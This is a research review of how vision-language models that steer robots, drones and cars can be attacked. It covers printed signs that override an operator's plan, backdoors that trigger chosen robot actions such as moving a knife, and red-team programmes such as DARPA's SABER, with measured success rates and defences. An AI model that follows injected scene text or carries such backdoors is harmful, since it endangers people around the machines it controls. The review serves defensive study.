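A vision-language model lets a robot respond to things its designers never listed, such as a handwritten sign at a roadworks. It also creates a new weakness, because the model can read any sentence in view and cannot reliably tell the operator's words from those on a poster. If a poster changes the plan, the controller receives a wrong command that looks normal. A conventional sign detector chooses from a fixed list of signs, so a false sign can cause only a few kinds of error.

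### Printed text in front of the camera

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested how often text in the scene could change a model's decision. Their attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software, but knows the task and the operator's prompt and can try out texts on the model beforehand. The targets were GPT-4o, a proprietary OpenAI model, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open one, both from 2024. There were three tasks:

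- **Landing.** A drone chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one in simulated images.
- **Driving.** DriveLM, a driving system, chooses an action from real street photographs in which a wrong choice could cause a collision.
- **Tracking.** CloudTrack, a search system for drones, decides whether a car in a simulated street is the police car it is looking for.

The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The "new" images are ones the attacker had not used to prepare the text.

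| Task | GPT-4o: no attack | GPT-4o: attack | GPT-4o: attack, new images | InternVL: no attack | InternVL: attack | InternVL: attack, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 68.1% | 71.4% | 15.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 6.2% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 29.4% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 14.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The paper also reports 72.8% for landing with GPT-4o. InternVL often made the wrong choice without any attack, so the text added only about 25 percentage points to its driving error rate. On new images, the attack worked better on GPT-4o, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to that model's better ability to read text.

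The researchers then ran the landing task in a closed-loop simulation, where the view changed as the drone flew. Without an attack, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the other, debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs, even though it saw the sign from several heights and angles.

The physical test used a small robot car with a second car blocking its way. GPT-4o's output was to drive on 87.8% of the time with a printed sign on the blocking car, 92.5% with the sign beside the route, and 4.3% without a sign. The figures for InternVL were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4% respectively. These percentages appear to count decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that printed signs also overrode the car's navigation as it drove through a university building.

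In one written explanation, GPT-4o identified the car ahead and noted the risk of a collision, but chose to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Its perception was correct but its plan was wrong, so a better object detector would not have helped. Defences against altered pixels may not help much either. A conventional adversarial patch covering 5.5% of the image changed the landing decision of a third model, LLaVA, only 10% of the time, and a patch covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The models differ, so the comparison with printed text is only approximate.

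### Backdoors in models that move robots

A backdoor can sit unnoticed in a model that an operator downloads or pays someone else to train, whereas an attack that uses a sign needs the sign to be in view, where a passer-by may read it. *BadVLA* (2025) presents the first untargeted backdoor for vision-language-action models. A single visual trigger disrupted the robot's behaviour across several tasks, while performance without the trigger stayed normal.

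Later backdoors are designed to cause particular actions. One reviewed in *AttackVLA* makes the robot open its gripper, and the paper adds another meant to produce a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. *TMT* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor on a real robot told to put a carrot in a pot. The robot normally did so, but when an eggplant was on the table, it picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace. An alarm that detects only clumsy or jerky motion might miss this.

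In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) report that new backdoors in the SmolVLA model succeeded 63% to 71% of the time in tests on data from a small robot arm. The model still performed perfectly on clean tasks, and a detector that had caught nearly all the older backdoors missed most of the new ones.

Defenders can try to repair the model or monitor it during use. In preliminary tests, *TMT* found that models infected with three different backdoors still completed 91.8% to 94.6% of tasks on clean inputs after repair. The repair therefore did little damage, but these figures don't measure how much of each backdoor it removed.

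*TrustVLA* (2026) is for users who can't retrain the model but can inspect its internal signals and record a few clean runs. It focuses on triggers that occupy a small part of the image, such as a patch or an object. Some triggers are harder to deal with because hiding them would also hide the robot's target, such as an eggplant it has to pick up. In such cases, the method is meant to stop the robot safely instead of finishing the task. An attacker could then use the trigger to halt the robot, much as some backdoors force classifiers to abstain.

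### Disturbing several channels

Most tests of disturbances use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models against 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. These affected the camera images, the instructions, the robot's sense of its own position, the movement commands or the surroundings. The models' success rates were 79% to 97% without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting success rates to a third of their normal level on average.

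Performance declined gradually in some models and collapsed suddenly in others. At three increasing strengths of motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5%, 28.6% and 2.2% of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three. When the instruction contained distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% even at the mildest setting.

Studies disagree about which channel is weakest. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, found that movement commands were the most fragile. Errors of 2.5% of the permitted range cut the success rate of the model $\pi_0$ from 96% to 52.4%, and errors of 5% made it fail completely. This is probably because the model learned from recorded demonstrations, and a small error takes the arm to positions that no demonstration covered. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, disturbing movements reduced models' success less than disturbing images or instructions.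 The ranking depends partly on how strong each group made its disturbances.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position did the most harm, while changes to the instruction did less harm than most other disturbances. The paper's explanation is that models often work out the task from the picture and rely less on the instruction than expected. Such a robot might ignore a genuine correction as well as a malicious instruction.

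Chen and colleagues applied one disturbance at a time, so their results describe a one-of-several threat. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) also tested some pairs of disturbances. The next table uses their results for meaningless text at the end of the instruction and random blocking of the image. The expected figure is the success rate if the two disturbances don't interact, calculated with the product rule described earlier.

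| Model before protective training | Normal success | Text alone | Blocking alone | Expected together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.3% | 25.8% | 35.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 91.1% | 93.5% |
| $\pi_0$ | 89.8% | 39.0% | 87.3% | 37.9% | 39.8% |

OpenVLA succeeded less than half as often as expected, which suggests that the disturbances reinforced each other. This may be because the model needed the picture more when the instruction was unclear. The other two models showed no such effect, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another, even for the same pair of disturbances. Nobody designed the text and the blocking to work together, and an attacker who did might cause a larger loss.

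### Whether training carries over to new disturbances

Guo and colleagues trained models against several disturbances at once. Their method finds the movement error that the model handles worst and trains against it. It also teaches the model to make the same movement when the images or instructions are disturbed, focusing on whichever input disturbance currently does the most harm. On $\pi_0$, this raised average success under 17 disturbances from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without disturbances fell slightly, from 96.0% to 95.5%. Choosing the disturbances at random gave an average of 61.8%, slightly worse than no extra training.

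Success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8% when an external force pushed the robot, which the method had not trained on. Some protection carried over between channels. Training only against movement errors raised success with dead camera pixels from 20.8% to 40.8%, but lowered success with rotated images from 73.3% to 64.1%.

When Guo and colleagues combined one input disturbance with one movement disturbance, the full method succeeded 14.5 percentage points more often than $\pi_0$. They chose the pairs at random, so the result shows resistance to a combination of faults more than to a coordinated attack. On a real robot arm trained with 25 demonstrations per task, the full method's advantage under disturbances was 65.6 points. More training data reduced this advantage. On one task, $\pi_0$'s success rate rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65.0% with 100, but the full method still reached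 95.0%.

Xie and colleagues trained first on disturbed data and then on clean data, and left some disturbances out of training to test whether the protection carried over to new ones. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 47.1% to 68.1% under familiar text disturbances and from 44.9% to 55.8% under new ones. Under familiar image disturbances it rose less, from 47.0% to 51.3%, and under new ones it was practically unchanged, at 68.6% before and after.

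The strength of a disturbance matters as well as its kind. In a separate comparison with heavy image noise, Xie and colleagues' method raised OpenVLA's success rate only from 0.8% to 1.0%, while Guo's method reached 60.9%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger noise in Guo's training. Similarly, image classifiers were best protected against alterations close to those used in training.

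The trials on a real robot were small and had mixed results. With misleading text at the start of the instruction, the model put a carrot in a bowl in all ten attempts after training and in none before. On a second task, moving a cube to a plate, training raised the number of successes with misleading text from one to two, but successes without any disturbance fell from eight out of ten to six.

### Separating the operator's instructions from text in the scene

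Ignoring all text in the scene would stop attacks like CHAI, but it would also make a car ignore a road worker's stop sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "turn right" sign. The words alone don't show whether the sign would direct a car around a roadblock or off a cliff.

Their defence uses three agents. The first reports the text and symbols in the scene, the second compares them with the user's instruction and decides which should take priority, and the third writes the plan. Chang and colleagues tested this with seven models, including newer ones like GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores below show how often the plan moved closer to the goal of the added text than to the user's goal, so a low score is better for misleading text and a high one for helpful warnings.

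| Model | Misleading text: no defence | Misleading text: full defence | Helpful text: no defence | Helpful text: full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

With the defence, the other two models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, scored 0.7% and 2.3% for misleading text and 90% and 91% for helpful text. Most of the improvement thus came from following genuine warnings. Without the defence, GPT-5 resisted every misleading text in this test but also ignored nearly all the helpful ones. The deciding step is essential. With only the agent that reads the scene, Gemini's score for misleading text rose from 5.5% to 36.0%, probably because that agent drew attention to the text without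 evaluating it.

These figures don't show that the defence would stop an attack as effective as CHAI, because the misleading text in the table succeeded at most 11.5% of the time even without a defence. The study also covered image editing as well as robots, and in image editing a successful attack changes an editing plan rather than causing an accident. Chang and colleagues report that the defence also worked on a physical system. But all three agents depend on the same camera, and an adaptive attacker could write text aimed at the agent that makes the decision.

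Another option is to authenticate instructions so that the robot obeys only people it can identify. Burbano and colleagues think this could work in a household but not on a public street, where a robot may have to respond to a stranger directing traffic. They also suggest filters for text in images, additional safety training and provable defences against patches, but they didn't test any of these. For future work, UC Santa Cruz lists authenticating instructions and checking them against the robot's mission.

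### Independent checks and limits on movement

A separate sensor could check the plan before the robot acts on it. In the landing task, a lidar could measure whether the chosen roof was flat and clear, regardless of the sign on it. A second vision-language model using the same camera would be a weaker check, since one sign could mislead both models. The separate sensor also has to measure the property the task depends on. In the tracking task, a lidar can confirm that an object is a car but not that it belongs to the police.

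The boat experiments described earlier tested cross-checking only with ordinary detectors, and cross-checking helped much less against several false signals than against one. Combined attacks could also defeat it in systems controlled by vision-language models. An attacker who used a laser as well as the rooftop sign might also hide the debris from the lidar.

Hard limits on the model's output can cap speed and force, or keep the robot from getting closer to an obstacle than its braking distance. In the robot-car test, a distance limit could have prevented a collision even when GPT-4o's output was to drive on, provided the distance reading was correct. Independent fallback controllers have kept simulated and real vehicles within similar limits, but those tests didn't involve vision-language models.

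Limits on movement don't detect a wrong goal. The robot that picked up the knife might have stayed within every limit on speed and force, and a rule against touching knives would work only if the robot could reliably recognise them. A drone can also land at a permitted speed on a roof that an attacker chose. A lidar check that rejects the roof would prevent the dangerous landing, but the drone would still need somewhere safe to land.

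## Red-team programmes and records from deployed systems

In most of the experiments described so far, one group of researchers chose the vehicle, the attack and the measure of success. A red team has less control, because it is permitted to attack a system that other people built, preferably in conditions like those in which the system will be used. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has set up one programme to develop better defences for learned models and another to attack finished vehicles.

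### GARD and defences against whole classes of attack

When DARPA (2019) announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), it said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. Adversarial training has this weakness. GARD aimed to find defences against broad categories of attack and to develop a theory of why learned models are vulnerable.

The programme also tried to improve testing. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the usual measures of robustness were often too simple to be relevant to security, so the programme would evaluate defences in set scenarios on a new testbed. In December 2021, DARPA released the testbed, datasets and tools to the public (DARPA, 2021). They include Armory, a virtual platform for repeatable tests, and APRICOT, a dataset for measuring how well printed patches fool object detectors in real scenes.

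Common tests make results easier to compare, which matters because scores can depend heavily on who runs the test, as DeLorean's did. But a virtual platform can't show how a defence performs on a moving vehicle. DARPA's page also gives no success rates for the defences GARD produced. A defence that works against every category of attack separately, as GARD intended, could still fail against two at once.

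### SABER and attacks on finished vehicles

DARPA's second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), addresses combined attacks. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, explains that researchers know several ways to attack military AI but haven't fully explored how an adversary could combine them. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, claims that no work had combined physical attacks, attacks on learned models, software intrusion and electronic warfare all at once. Researchers had already tested smaller combinations, such as the printed patch that works only when sound disturbs the camera.

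SABER has two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle as it crosses terrain to a goal. In the second, the team tries to stop a drone from completing a reconnaissance or strike mission. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments.

The red-team rules in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) address several weaknesses of laboratory work. The red team has to gain access to the system as well as exploit it, whereas many earlier experiments inserted false readings directly into the software. It also has to consider effects on several sensors. The amount of information it receives will vary, which should show how much an attacker's knowledge matters.

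DARPA also plans to test poisoned data, but doesn't guarantee that the vehicle's developers will retrain their models on it. If they don't, the data won't affect the models, and DARPA can't test a backdoor together with its trigger.

The programme excludes large language models. An intrusion or false signal counts only if it harms an AI component, so an attack that misleads a conventional position filter might not count even if the vehicle crashes. Improving the defences is also out of scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the developers.

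SABER's main measure is the effectiveness of the red team:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1. The goal is to raise $R$ 40% above its starting value by the last experiment of each exercise.

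This increase could occur without the attacks doing more damage. If the three weights are equal, an attack reduces the vehicle's speed to 60% of normal, and $T$ and $C$ are both 0.5, then $R$ is 1.875. The red team could raise it by 40% by cutting the combined time and cost by 46%, without slowing the vehicle further. Speed is also an awkward measure of resilience. A vehicle that slows down because its sensors disagree may have responded sensibly, but under the formula, this counts as a success for the attackers.

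The slides define $P$ using performance under attack, but a table for the drone exercise uses the mission failure rate instead. If the drone normally succeeds in 90% of missions, an attack that reduces this to 30% gives $P = 0.7/0.9 = 0.78$ by the table's definition. A much weaker attack, which leaves success at 80%, gives 0.22 and therefore a higher $R$. Using the success rate under attack gives 0.33 and 0.89, which puts the two attacks in the right order.

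In describing its *SABER* programme, DARPA calls the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown", but the programme may add little to what the public knows. It is classified at the Secret level, and its researchers need DARPA's approval to publish anything. Proposals were due in May 2025 for a 24-month programme, so on its original schedule it would still be running in October 2026. DARPA's public pages describe the goals and methods but give no results. Any results it releases may also be selective, since a military has most reason to keep its most serious weaknesses secret.

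### Altered traffic signs and production cars

Cars on sale to the public are easier to study. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that altered signs could consistently fool one commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. This showed that such attacks were possible, but not how many other cars were vulnerable.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They prepared each attack on two publicly available detectors, because the carmakers' software was secret, and then drove the cars past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits;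 one of these recognised both. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and the researchers tested each one three times.

Only two combinations worked, a success rate of 6.7%. In the original papers, the same attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time on average when transferred to detectors they weren't designed for. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One of them used an attack that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. The attack with the best original rate, 89.8%, failed against every car. Laboratory success rates were therefore too high on average and a poor guide to which attack would work on a particular car.

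The sample supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Three failed attacks in three runs are compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. They also measured whether the correct sign appeared on the car's display, not whether the car stopped or changed speed. An attacker who owned the target car could adjust the stickers after each failure, which the study didn't try.

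### How memory helps and harms

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a normal sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the detection until they had passed that place, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps one for less than three seconds.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work continuously until the car passes the sign, because a single correct detection is enough for the car to remember it. To create a false sign, the attack has to work only once. If the sign is in view for $m$ periods, each long enough for the car to store a detection, and the attack succeeds in each with probability $x$, the chances of success are

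$$\text{hiding: } x^m \qquad\qquad \text{creating: } 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and creating 97%. The researchers applied this idea to measurements of the three attacks at different distances from the sign. The table compares the average success rate in single camera frames with the estimated rate against a car with memory. The "known detector" is the one the attacker designed the stickers for, and the "other detectors" are six the attacker didn't use. The last column shows results on the production cars.

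| Hiding attack | Known detector: frames | Known detector: with memory | Other detectors: frames | Other detectors: with memory | Successful combinations on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

RP2's average success rate obscures its weakness at close range. Against the known detector, it hid the sign almost every time at distances above 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. A car with memory would probably detect the sign at that closer range, if it hadn't already.

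Memory doesn't explain everything, since the one car without it resisted all six versions of the attacks and the car they fooled had it. The formula also treats each period as an independent attempt, although the same sticker in the same light is likely to keep working or keep failing. If the periods were perfectly correlated, memory would make no difference and both chances would be $x$.

Driving speed also affects whether an attack succeeds. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, which gave each car about 22 seconds to detect a sign over 50 metres. At 30 mph it would have had less than 4 seconds. If an attack works 90% of the time in each one-second period, the formula gives it a 9% chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach at 5 mph and a 68% chance at 30 mph. The low-speed tests, run in a rooftop car park, may therefore have made the cars look more resistant than they would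 be on a road.

The production-car tests covered only hiding attacks, so the greater danger from false signs is a prediction of the model. Wang and colleagues measured SIB's false signs on the six other detectors and estimated a 64.2% success rate against a car with memory, about five times the rate for hiding attacks.

A car could instead store a sign only after detecting it in at least three of five periods. An attack that creates a false sign in 20% of periods would then succeed 6% of the time, compared with 67% under the present rule. But an attack that hides a real sign in 80% of periods would succeed 94% of the time instead of 33%. The same trade-off arises when a camera and lidar disagree. A designer who knows only that attacks are possible can't choose the best rule without deciding which error is worse. Missing a real stop sign is probably worse than braking suddenly for a false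 one, though both are dangerous.

### Interference with satellite navigation

Interference with satellite navigation is a much more common problem for deployed systems than altered signs. European Space Agency slides connected with 2024 jamming tests in Norway report a notable increase in jamming and spoofing since February 2022, the month of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They also cite an estimate that losing satellite navigation would cost the UK economy more than £7.64 billion a week. The estimate is for a hypothetical outage and covers power grids, finance and telecommunications as well as transport.

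An increase in reported incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many journeys were at risk and what share of incidents were noticed. Suppose monthly reports from aircraft in a region rise from 100 to 300. If traffic also doubled and a new receiver warning doubled the share of incidents that crews noticed, the true rate per flight would have fallen by a quarter. Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing because the receiver loses its position, so the statistics probably undercount successful spoofing.

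In aviation, the spoofing incidents mentioned earlier also corrupted the inertial fallback, so crews lost two sources of position at once to a single kind of attack. Crews in this situation still have their instruments for height and speed, ground-based radio aids where these exist, and air traffic control, but using each of these takes more attention than reading an automatic position.

Military drones increasingly fall back on a learned model when they lose contact with their operator. Bastian's slides describe work to add AI to drones so that they can finish a mission after electronic warfare cuts the operator's control. Jamming then forces the drone to rely on its camera and object detector, which are the parts that SABER's red team will attack. An attacker who jams the drone first makes a hidden target or decoy more likely to work, because the operator who might have noticed it is no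 longer watching the video.

### What ESA's studies of automated driving found

ESA funded two parallel studies of positioning for automated driving, and both concluded that accuracy is not the main problem. ESA's *Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL1-115 bis "ADAS Technology and PNT"* describes the trend as a move from "accuracy" to "trust". Even if a car's position estimate is accurate to within 10 centimetres most of the time, the car still needs to detect when the estimate is wrong.

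In *ESA NAVISP EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT*, Säger, Mänz and Halft (2026) scored 24 planned uses of automated vehicles, from automated parking to firefighting, on ten aspects of positioning, such as accuracy, availability and redundancy. A score below 0.5 meant no significant gap, and one above 2.5 meant that the gap made the use impossible. The largest gaps were in availability, robustness to interference and proof that the system works safely.

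The scores are expert judgements by a venture firm, not measurements of vehicles. Technical performance averaged 1.57 and economic viability 1.86, which Säger and colleagues present as evidence that cost and approval are bigger obstacles than technology. Both averages fall in the scale's band for uses with strong limitations, so the difference is weak evidence for that ranking. Redundancy scored as a smaller gap than most, but Säger and colleagues warn against neglecting it, because vehicles need it to degrade gracefully when a sensor or radio link fails.

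The second study, KENOTOM's *NAVISP-EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT* (2026), lists 38 obstacles, including 6 on cybersecurity and 8 on regulation and safety. It concludes that satellite navigation alone can't keep a car's position error within 10 centimetres 95% of the time, particularly with cheap receivers. Fusion with other sensors helps, but it adds cost and computation, and it requires calibration that manufacturers have to repeat if a shock moves a sensor. These factors affect which fusion methods are deployed, but laboratory comparisons seldom include them.

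Most of the obstacles in the KENOTOM study arise without an attacker. Tall buildings reflect satellite signals, and tunnels block them. Laboratory research concentrates on clever deceptions, but these studies suggest that operators lose track of their position more often for ordinary reasons. The two problems can overlap, because a car that often loses the signal in normal use has to tolerate gaps and sudden corrections, and an attacker can imitate both.

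### When the fallback runs out

Inertial sensors are the usual first fallback when the satellite signal disappears, but how long a vehicle can rely on them depends on the accuracy it needs. The drone in an earlier example had 20 seconds. With the same accelerometer error, a car that has to stay within 10 centimetres has only 2 seconds. Wheel sensors can extend this considerably, but an intruder on the car's network could falsify their readings. KENOTOM includes such false odometry among the risks.

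Cameras and lidar can take over from satellite navigation by recognising landmarks, and underground mining vehicles already navigate without satellite signals. On roads, rain, fog and snow make both sensors less accurate, so a jammer that a car could tolerate on a clear day might stop it in fog. The effect resembles a combined attack, although the attacker only jammed the signal and may not have planned for the fog.

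Mines and farms have adopted automation faster than public roads, partly because operators can control who enters the site. KENOTOM dates one manufacturer's driverless haulage trucks to 2008. Their long service is good evidence that they work, but weak evidence that they can resist deliberate interference, since few attackers get near them. A stopped truck in a mine also does less harm than a stopped car on a motorway, so a simple fallback such as stopping is enough.

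A robotaxi's last fallback is often a person in a control room. ESA's summary of the July study lists a positioning device for remote operation among the proposed projects, which suggests that this fallback may also need trustworthy position data. The remote operator also needs a radio link, so interference with both the link and the satellite signal could disable the car's normal navigation and its backup at the same time.

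Remote operators can be overwhelmed even when every communications link works. Suppose a fleet of 200 robotaxis has four operators. Each car normally asks for help once every five hours, and each request takes three minutes. The fleet therefore makes 40 requests an hour, which keeps two operators busy. If interference across the city makes every car ask at once, the operators have 600 minutes of work, and the last car waits almost two and a half hours. Meanwhile, the stopped cars may block one another and the emergency services.

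A power cut that turned off the city's traffic lights could create the same queue without any attack, so operators can prepare for this failure without predicting every attack. They can test the system by making all the cars request help at once. Hiring enough people for that rare moment would be expensive, so the cars need a safe way to leave the traffic lane without help. Staggering the requests would spread out the work but would not reduce the total.

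### Why a combined attack could escape the record

There is especially little public evidence on poisoning combined with spoofing in the field. According to DARPA's programme page, even single attacks on learned models had not been practically demonstrated in operational settings. This scarcity is only weak evidence that combined attacks don't happen, because an investigator would have trouble recognising one.

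To confirm spoofing, investigators need the raw signals the receiver picked up, or at least detailed measurements of them. To confirm a backdoor, they need the exact version of the model, the input that triggered it and preferably the training data. Different companies may hold this evidence, and a vehicle's log may keep only the final position and the chosen action. If investigators could identify spoofing in half the cases where it happened and a backdoor in a tenth, and their chances of identifying each were independent, they would identify both in only 5% of combined attacks. They would attribute many of the others to one of the attacks alone, or to an ordinary sensor or software fault.

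The cause of a failure can be hard to establish even when there is no attacker, as the dispute over the Amazon drone crashes in Oregon showed. A combined attack could look very similar, with a sensor giving false readings and recently updated software reacting badly to them.

Red-team exercises avoid this uncertainty because the attackers know what they did and when. They can also repeat an attack with one part removed to find out how much the other part contributed. SABER could produce such records for a real ground vehicle and drone, but civilian operators would benefit only if DARPA allowed the records to be published.
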